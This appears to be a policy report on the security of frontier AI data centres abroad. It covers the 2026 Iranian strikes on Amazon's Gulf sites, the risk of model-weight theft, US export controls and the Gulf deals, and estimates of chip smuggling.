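Even a host government that keeps its agreements with a developer may be unable to protect the developer's data centre from attack by another country. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, described this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

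### Damage and repairs

Drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A fire broke out, and the authorities cut power to a group of the company's buildings. Amazon at first expected restoration to take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. In Bahrain, a drone came down near a third Amazon data centre. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the outages disrupted banking and payments.

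Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", which have separate buildings and equipment so that a failure in one leaves the others running. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires were unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. But a war endangers every zone at once. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE on the same day.

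The sites have since been attacked more than once, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Repeated attacks may explain why the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones, although the first reports mentioned a single site. By 30 April Amazon had stopped billing customers in both regions and was warning that repairs would take months.

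On 15 September, more than six months into the outage, Amazon said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that Amazon has not disclosed how many customers lost data. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and expected that replacing the damaged equipment would take months more. It promised an update "in the coming months" but gave no date for restoring service.

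Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon sells cloud services to the US military, so a developer that shares a building or a cloud provider with the military may become a target because of another customer's work.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

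About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible targets in the Gulf. In April its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

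Secrecy was unlikely to protect the campus for long, because commercial satellites can photograph building work on that scale. The air defences around the nearby base may help protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit the campus instead.

Iran had not carried out the threat by June, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The war has not stopped construction. By December, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished 300 MW of data centres in the UAE, including the campus's first two buildings, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Nobody has yet tested how well these data centres would withstand an attack.

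The fighting has become less frequent but has not ended. A ceasefire in April failed to settle the conflict, and a memorandum in June collapsed within weeks. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, with mines in the water and a US blockade of Iranian ports. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned that things could "go out of control" at any moment, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026). He repeated that Iran targets US bases and not its neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with the Revolutionary Guard's claim about Amazon. Fighting between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, a Yemeni group that Iran backs, has escalated in recent months, so moving a project from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh might not make it safer.

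### From one campus to a network

The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after the first attacks. Six people told Reuters in September that it was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus, which was to cover 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Four of them expected it to build a network of data centres across the country instead. The first 1 GW would probably stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attacks.

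Officials are considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes equipment to intercept drones and missiles and to jam their signals. It will probably include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling too. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and timing. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go below ground.

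G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. This is compatible with what Reuters' sources said if G42 meant the first phase, which the sources also expected to continue.

Splitting the campus into several sites would limit the damage from any single strike. If five sites each had 1 GW, the loss of one would leave 80 per cent of the capacity. However, all five would still be within range of Iranian missiles, like Amazon's availability zones. Each site would also need its own guards, air defences and power connection, which could reduce the speed that made the UAE attractive.

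Dispersal may also make theft easier. Suppose that every site runs the same frontier model and thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each. With one site the risk is 10 per cent, but with five it is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.41, or 41 per cent.

This is an upper estimate because it treats the five risks as unrelated. Sites with the same operator and software would tend to be secure or insecure together. A developer could also keep its newest weights at one or two of the sites, but that would concentrate its most valuable work again.

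### Insurance and the two war scenarios

Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, so owners have to buy war cover separately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the war began, from about $260,000 to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers also reduced the amounts they would cover.

At that price, war insurance could cost more than electricity. Power for a 100 MW site costs about $66 million a year at US prices. If the quoted price was for a year, insuring $2 billion of buildings and equipment would cost $100 million, which is more than free electricity would save.

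In the Carnegie model, the UAE has a small lead over the United States in peacetime. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tested two scenarios in which the war continues to affect construction.

| Assumption or result for the UAE | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
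| Value compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries in the prolonged war. From its peacetime lead of 3.5 per cent, it loses 5.2 percentage points in the short war and 11.3 in the prolonged one, or roughly $520 million and $1.1 billion on a $10 billion site. Delay would explain about two-thirds of the loss in the short war and half in the prolonged one, based on the same model's estimates for a US site, where a six-month delay costs $353 million and a one-year delay $543 million.

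Neither scenario quite matches what has happened. The conflict is in its tenth month, closer to the prolonged-war scenario, but G42 finished its first buildings in about the expected time. Insurance could also be much more expensive than the model assumes. A price of $5 million for $100 million of cover is a rate of 5 per cent, five times the rate in the worse scenario, though it may have been a brief peak. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their estimates highly uncertain and expect other costs that are harder to price, such as hazard pay for engineers and disruption at the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive.

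A year's delay to a project in Texas costs the developer about 5.5 per cent, so a 1.7 per cent loss would probably not deter it from choosing Abu Dhabi instead. A 7.8 per cent loss would outweigh the delay. The war has therefore removed much of the financial case for building in the UAE to avoid power shortages, unless the fighting ends soon.

### What an attack destroys

A missile can destroy a data centre's chips, cooling equipment and power lines, and so cut off its income. A new 100 MW AI data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month, so one that was offline from March to December would lose up to $1.8 billion in revenue. This is worse than opening late, because an owner who opens late can install new chips and still use them during their best years, while chips in a damaged building become outdated without earning anything.

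A model survives an attack on a data centre if the developer has a copy elsewhere. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach. The data that was permanently lost had been stored only in the damaged places.

Training is more vulnerable to a strike than serving users is, because the newest version of the model exists only at the training site until someone copies it elsewhere. To resume the run at another site, the developer also needs the training program's records of its progress, which can take up several times as much space as the weights. If a strike hits, the developer loses all the work done since the last copy left the site, and the time it takes to find an equally large cluster.

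Protecting weights against theft conflicts with protecting them against attack. A limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data makes weights very slow to steal, but also to back up. Staff could instead carry encrypted drives out of the country. With weekly trips, a strike could destroy up to seven days of training. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about 11 days, so a week's loss might be more than half of the run. Daily trips would reduce the loss but give thieves more drives to steal, and they might be impossible when a war closes the airports.

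### Evacuation and repair as a chance for theft

An attack might also make the weights easier to steal. None of the reports on the Amazon strikes mentions theft or states whether the buildings held a frontier model's weights, so what follows is inference from how data centres work.

After a strike, firefighters and police enter without the usual checks, and guards may have left. Power cuts can disable cameras and door locks. Repairs then bring in contractors for months, and a thief could take a drive from a pile of damaged equipment without anyone noticing. Tamper-evident seals would help little, because an inspector might not be able to tell whether the blast or a spy had broken one.

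A power cut also helps to protect the weights. Chips lose the contents of their memory when they shut down, and a thief still can't read an encrypted drive without the keys. The greater danger may come when the site reopens, if someone altered the servers during the repairs. A cautious developer would not send keys to any machine that had been in the building until its own staff had examined it, and might replace the machines altogether.

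### Will companies stay?

Amazon says it remains committed to customers in Bahrain and the UAE and is replacing the damaged equipment. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" with the UAE. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June forum who said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from investment in the Gulf. Demand is one reason to believe this. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing for AI still is.

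Daniel Benaim, a former US official now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long presented themselves as safe havens. He considers it vital to strengthen their infrastructure and expects every country in the region to look for ways to reassure investors.

Public promises to stay are weak evidence, because they are easy to make and a host government would resent anything else. A signed lease would be better evidence, but OpenAI still had none for the Abu Dhabi campus in September. Amazon's decision to replace its equipment is more persuasive because it involves spending money. But Amazon serves local banks and businesses that want their data nearby, which it can't easily do from a distant data centre. Training a model doesn't require being near customers in the Gulf. The war is therefore likely to discourage relocating training there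 more than ordinary expansion, and a developer that wants cheap or quickly available power for training could look at Finland or Canada instead.

### Attacks on sites at home

Data centres in the United States are also large, fixed targets. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier sites in the United States and China, Help Net Security reports, and an enemy could find these sites as easily as the researchers did. One of them, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws an estimated 751 MW.

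Iran's drones can't reach a data centre in Indiana from Iran, but an attacker could launch drones from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them to hit bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. Attackers could also target a data centre's power supply. In 2013, gunmen in California disabled 17 large transformers at a substation near San Jose and escaped. The researchers add that hackers could attack a site's cooling and power controls from anywhere, leaving less evidence of who was responsible.

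Such attacks would be more likely in the Gulf than in the United States, and could continue for longer. Iran could strike Amazon's Gulf sites repeatedly over several weeks, whereas a group hiding in Indiana would probably manage one attack before the police began looking for it. However, nearly three-quarters of the world's new AI capacity is in the United States, and a developer with all its sites there would have no other sites to use if a war reached American soil. A few sites in distant allied countries would let it keep working, but it would have more copies of the weights to guard.

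## Security conditions on foreign sites, and whether they weaken

A home state can't guard a data centre in another country, but it can set conditions before chips or weights leave its territory. The United States has unusual power to do this because nearly every frontier site outside China uses chips that US export law covers.

### How a home state sets terms

An export licence is the most direct tool for setting security conditions on foreign sites. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, can refuse a licence, limit the number of chips, or require the buyer to turn away Chinese customers. A company that breaks the conditions risks losing future supplies. But a chip licence protects model weights only if its conditions cover them.

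Licensing every shipment is slow, so BIS also approves operators in advance through its Validated End-User scheme. An operator that shows it meets standards for security and customer vetting can import chips without separate licences. BIS can inspect the operator's records and withdraw the approval. BIS opened the scheme to data centres in 2024, but a year later *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a Georgetown University brief, found no sign that any Gulf operator had joined. The requirements may have been too strict, or governments may have preferred to negotiate each project separately.

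In an agreement between governments, the host government can make promises that no company could, such as admitting US inspectors. A contract between companies can impose fines and send disputes to arbitration in another country, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the host country's courts. But a developer may hesitate to take action against a partner that owns the building it works in.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

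A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the most detailed conditions so far. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on the destination and where the buyer was headquartered.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed frontier weights |
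|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan and Norway | Few limits for companies based in these countries or the United States | Allowed for the same companies, in buildings that met security standards |
| Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–2027, plus those of approved operators | Allowed only for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, in buildings that met the standards |
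| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Normally refused | Normally refused |

A country in the middle group could double its allowance by giving the US government security assurances. A single buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's allowance.

The control on weights did not cover published models, or closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one. The threshold therefore rose as published models improved. The control did cover weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips, so a developer couldn't escape it by training a model in Malaysia instead of sending a finished one there.

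Approved operators had separate limits. An operator based in the United States or an allied country could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing in non-allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. US operators also had to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. An approved operator based elsewhere, such as G42, could install the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

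These limits would have allowed the first phase of Stargate UAE but not the full site. The first phase, equivalent to 253,000 H100s, would just have fitted within G42's limit for late 2026. The full site, at 2.02 million, would have been more than six times the 2027 limit. If a US company had owned all the chips instead, its 7 per cent limit would have required it to have about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide, more than the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

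The rule also required approved operators to get permission before training a closed frontier model outside the United States and the 18 allies. Without permission, they could still run inference there and adapt a finished model, using up to a quarter as much computing as the original training. A US developer short of power could therefore have trained in Canada or Finland, which both did well in the two economic models of where to build, but would have needed permission to train in Abu Dhabi.

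#### Standards for storing weights

Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor would check them every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or alarms with a 15-minute response. Operators also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, though no plan would stop the host country's army from taking them.

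The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to work out how fast each connection needed to send data and limit the connection to that rate. If someone could still extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully checked interface, such as one that returned a model's answers. Extracting a two-terabyte model takes six months at about 1 megabit per second, the rate used in the earlier calculation of how long a theft would take.

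Under the staff vetting rule, operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and had to look more closely at people who had worked for Chinese companies. The rule did not similarly exclude former officials of the host government, so it would have helped more against Chinese spies than against a host state that wanted the weights itself.

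Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, and to make others depend on American technology before China could offer an alternative. Rhodium also calls the rule highly interventionist. The rule split the European Union, since countries such as Poland were not among the 18. Its fixed chip limits could also quickly go out of date. The requirement to keep half of all computing at home would probably have changed little, because nearly three-quarters of the world's new capacity was going to the United States anyway.

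### Withdrawal and what came next

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to start complying, according to Kharon, which analyses sanctions and trade risks. BIS called the requirements burdensome. The standards for storing weights were not due to apply until January 2026, so no operator had to meet them.

BIS announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule in a press release, without formally removing it. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. The announcement also left the status of a 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad unclear until BIS confirmed the requirement in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the section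 that BIS then said it would not enforce.

No single rule has replaced the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration negotiated with individual Gulf states instead, and in July 2026 it loosened its controls on the UAE. Buyers that no longer need licences for AI chips include the UAE government, G42 and its cloud company Core42, as well as US companies in the country, such as Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE is now the only country in its export category outside the international groups that coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment.

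The November 2026 rule on remote access does not fill the gap for weights. American buyers are exempt from its licence requirement for Malaysia, although Morrison Foerster says the seller must report these transactions. A US developer can therefore take advanced chips to Malaysia or the UAE without a licence, so officials cannot use a licence application to set conditions on how it guards its weights.

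The US government can still restrict a model in other ways, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But an emergency order controls who may use a model and does not require a foreign data centre to vet its technicians or limit outgoing data in advance.

### The Microsoft, UAE and Saudi deals

There is no general standard for securing model weights, so the terms of individual projects matter more. The table compares the terms of four projects, mainly as Chavez described them in October 2025. Terms marked "expected" come from accounts of the negotiations.

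| | Microsoft and G42 (2024) | Stargate UAE (2025) | Amazon and Humain (2025) | Nvidia and Humain (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the chips | Microsoft, inside G42's buildings | US companies expected to run the AI systems in G42's buildings | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain runs its own models | Humain |
| Who may use them | Customers who pass checks that exclude Chinese entities | Rules for checking customers still to be agreed | No published limits beyond export law | Saudi government, industry and universities |
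| Chinese equipment and ties | G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies | Ban on Chinese technology and staff expected | No published terms | Ban on Chinese technology and staff expected |
| Who inspects | A joint company committee; BIS oversees the export licence | US inspection rights expected | No published inspection terms | US inspection rights expected |
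| What remains unpublished | The text of the agreement | Detailed security conditions | Ownership of the building and any security agreement | Any security agreement beyond export licences |

Microsoft's agreement with G42 has the most detailed known safeguards. Both governments contributed to the negotiations, but the contract is between the two companies. It requires G42 to follow US export law and meet higher security standards. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered, but did not necessarily install, a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and weights physically and in software.

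The agreement seems to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates in G42's buildings. Other G42 projects appear to fall outside it, even some that use Microsoft technology. Chavez also finds that the agreement did not require G42 to remove Huawei equipment or sell its Chinese investments. G42 decided on these steps separately, partly in anticipation of the agreement.

Stargate UAE has no publicly known company agreement of a comparable kind, and relies on a broader partnership between the US and UAE governments. The preliminary terms would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20 per cent going to G42 and the rest to US companies. BIS described the July 2026 change as consistent with a finalised version of this framework, but the full final terms are unpublished, and it is unclear whether the yearly limit survives. If it doesn't, a shortage of permitted chips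 may no longer threaten to slow Stargate UAE's later phases.

The Nvidia deal in Saudi Arabia gives the host the most control, since Humain, a state-owned company, runs the chips. That control would matter much more for American weights if a US developer rented the chips for a frontier model than if Humain trained only Saudi models, because Humain's staff would run the machines that held the developer's weights.

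### How the terms could weaken

#### Bargaining

The change for the UAE is the clearest documented loosening. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate over licences for companies like G42. This removes a regular opportunity to refuse a sale or add a condition. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would generally have limited such licences to one year.

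BIS justified the change by citing trade, investment, and decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, including during the 2026 war. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the new status would strengthen AI security. Core42 benefits directly from the change, so his assurance is weak evidence.

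Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment fund MGX had bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. These ties are a good reason to examine the decision, but they don't show that anyone traded away a security condition for money.

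The US government has openly relaxed a control in exchange for revenue in another case. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how BIS then adopted a more favourable policy for such sales. No comparable bargain over access to model weights is public.

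#### Speed

Construction in the UAE began before the US and UAE governments had agreed on detailed security terms. When the deal became public in May 2025, workers had already broken ground on the first gigawatt. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) expected a joint working group to settle the rules for checking customers before the chips started running. In October, Chavez reported that the security conditions were still unresolved and that the US government had not yet authorised the advanced chips.

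That delay suggests officials had not skipped the checks. But negotiating late gives both sides a reason to accept weaker terms, because every month of delay leaves an expensive building empty. The claim that haste will leave weights less secure at Stargate UAE is still a prediction, since there is no public account of an inspection there.

#### Local operation

A US company might run a site at first, then hand over more of the work as local staff gain experience. Chavez uses the term "drift" for when a site gradually moves beyond effective US oversight. In Chavez's example, an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change seems minor, but after several additions the site is far larger than the one officials approved, and nobody has reviewed it as a whole.

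This example is hypothetical, since none of the four deals has a documented handover from a US operator to a local one. In the Nvidia deal, Humain operates the chips from the beginning, so US officials can at least see who is in charge before approving the sale. A gradual handover might be harder to notice, especially if the US company's name stayed on the contract.

#### Too few inspections

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that preventing diversion would be easy because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks. At 72 chips to a rack, 500,000 chips would fill about 7,000 racks, which a small team could plausibly count. Patel and colleagues also favour unannounced inspections, because someone with physical access to a chip can make its software report a false location.

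Inspectors learn almost nothing about the security of weights by counting racks, because a thief can copy a model without moving a server. To protect weights, they would need to examine network limits, access records and the people allowed inside, which takes more time and expertise. Chavez finds that no central US body is responsible for monitoring how American AI technology is used abroad, and expects the workload to grow sharply as exports increase. The effect of this gap on the security of weights is undocumented.

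### Smuggled chips as a test of enforcement

The United States has not fully enforced a much simpler condition, that certain chips must not reach China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end exceeds the computing capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reached this figure in two ways. One started with twelve alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to account for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

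For the other method, Epoch multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed that dealers handled about four-fifths of the trade, so it raised the total to include buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000. Epoch then combined the two results, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases.

Both estimates draw on some of the same cases, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. Epoch also had to guess the share of smuggling that investigators detect. It assumed about a quarter, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thought anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10 per cent detection rate as at 80 per cent.

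Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, and the allegations are unproven.

The other case involves data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Counting racks helped reveal the gap of about 50,000, but an inspector without the import records might have found nothing wrong. Those records can't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

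C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, used narrower but more concrete evidence. It searched Chinese government records, Asian trade data and company registers, and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

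These amounts are tiny compared with those in the Supermicro allegations, so they are better evidence of how chips are moved than of how many are. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents it could find, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. It also found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. It recommends checking who has the chips after a sale, since a buyer's paperwork may look convincing at the time of the order.

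Chip smuggling is only indirect evidence about the security of model weights. A chip smuggler often works with the buyer, who has no interest in reporting the crime, whereas a developer wants to keep its weights secret. Patel and colleagues consider diversion of chips from the UAE unlikely because US cloud companies, or firms closely linked to them, would use most of the chips. The smuggling record is therefore weaker evidence about a building run by Microsoft than about one run by an obscure intermediary.

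Weights are harder to protect than chips in other respects. Smuggling tens of thousands of chips means filling lorries, passing through customs and leaving racks empty, while copying a model leaves the original in place. If officials took months or years to notice that chips worth billions of dollars were missing, they would probably struggle to notice a copied model on their own. The smuggling cases are good evidence that a signed promise is not enough, but they don't show how often weights would be stolen.

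### Strict or loose terms

Some supporters of looser terms argue that strict ones would push host states towards Chinese suppliers, and the United States would then have no say in how the data centres operated. Chavez writes that Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies do not wait for American decisions, and that the United States could lose the market to them if its rules are slow or complicated. A host that bought Chinese chips might also welcome Chinese engineers, who could then work near any American weights in the same country.

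This argument depends on China having enough chips to export. In early 2025 Rhodium Group thought that shortages might keep Chinese suppliers from exporting, but reported signs that the factories making Huawei's chips were improving. A few months later Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell its AI chips abroad. By the Institute for Progress estimate cited earlier, the 500,000 chips a year planned for the UAE would be roughly three to eight times Huawei's total output in 2026.

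For now, a Gulf state that wants gigawatts of AI computing has no realistic Chinese alternative, so the United States can probably insist on strict terms without losing the deal. A host that wants only a small site, or is content with an open Chinese model, has more choice. The US bargaining position will weaken if Chinese chip production grows, which is a reason to agree on long-lasting conditions while hosts still need American chips.

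If the United States supplies chips on loose terms, without requiring good security for the weights, it could keep the customer but have the model stolen. It would also have less to offer later in exchange for better security, because the host would already have the chips. It could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but it would have to be willing to harm its own companies in that country.

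The choice can differ for chips and weights. Chavez recommends quick access for trusted allies and, where local courts can't support oversight, direct contractual control, constant monitoring and limited exposure to the most advanced models. A Gulf state could then get the chips it wants for its own AI services while US developers kept their newest weights elsewhere. A host that only wants computing power would give up little under this arrangement, but one that also wants frontier models it can run without American permission would give up much more.
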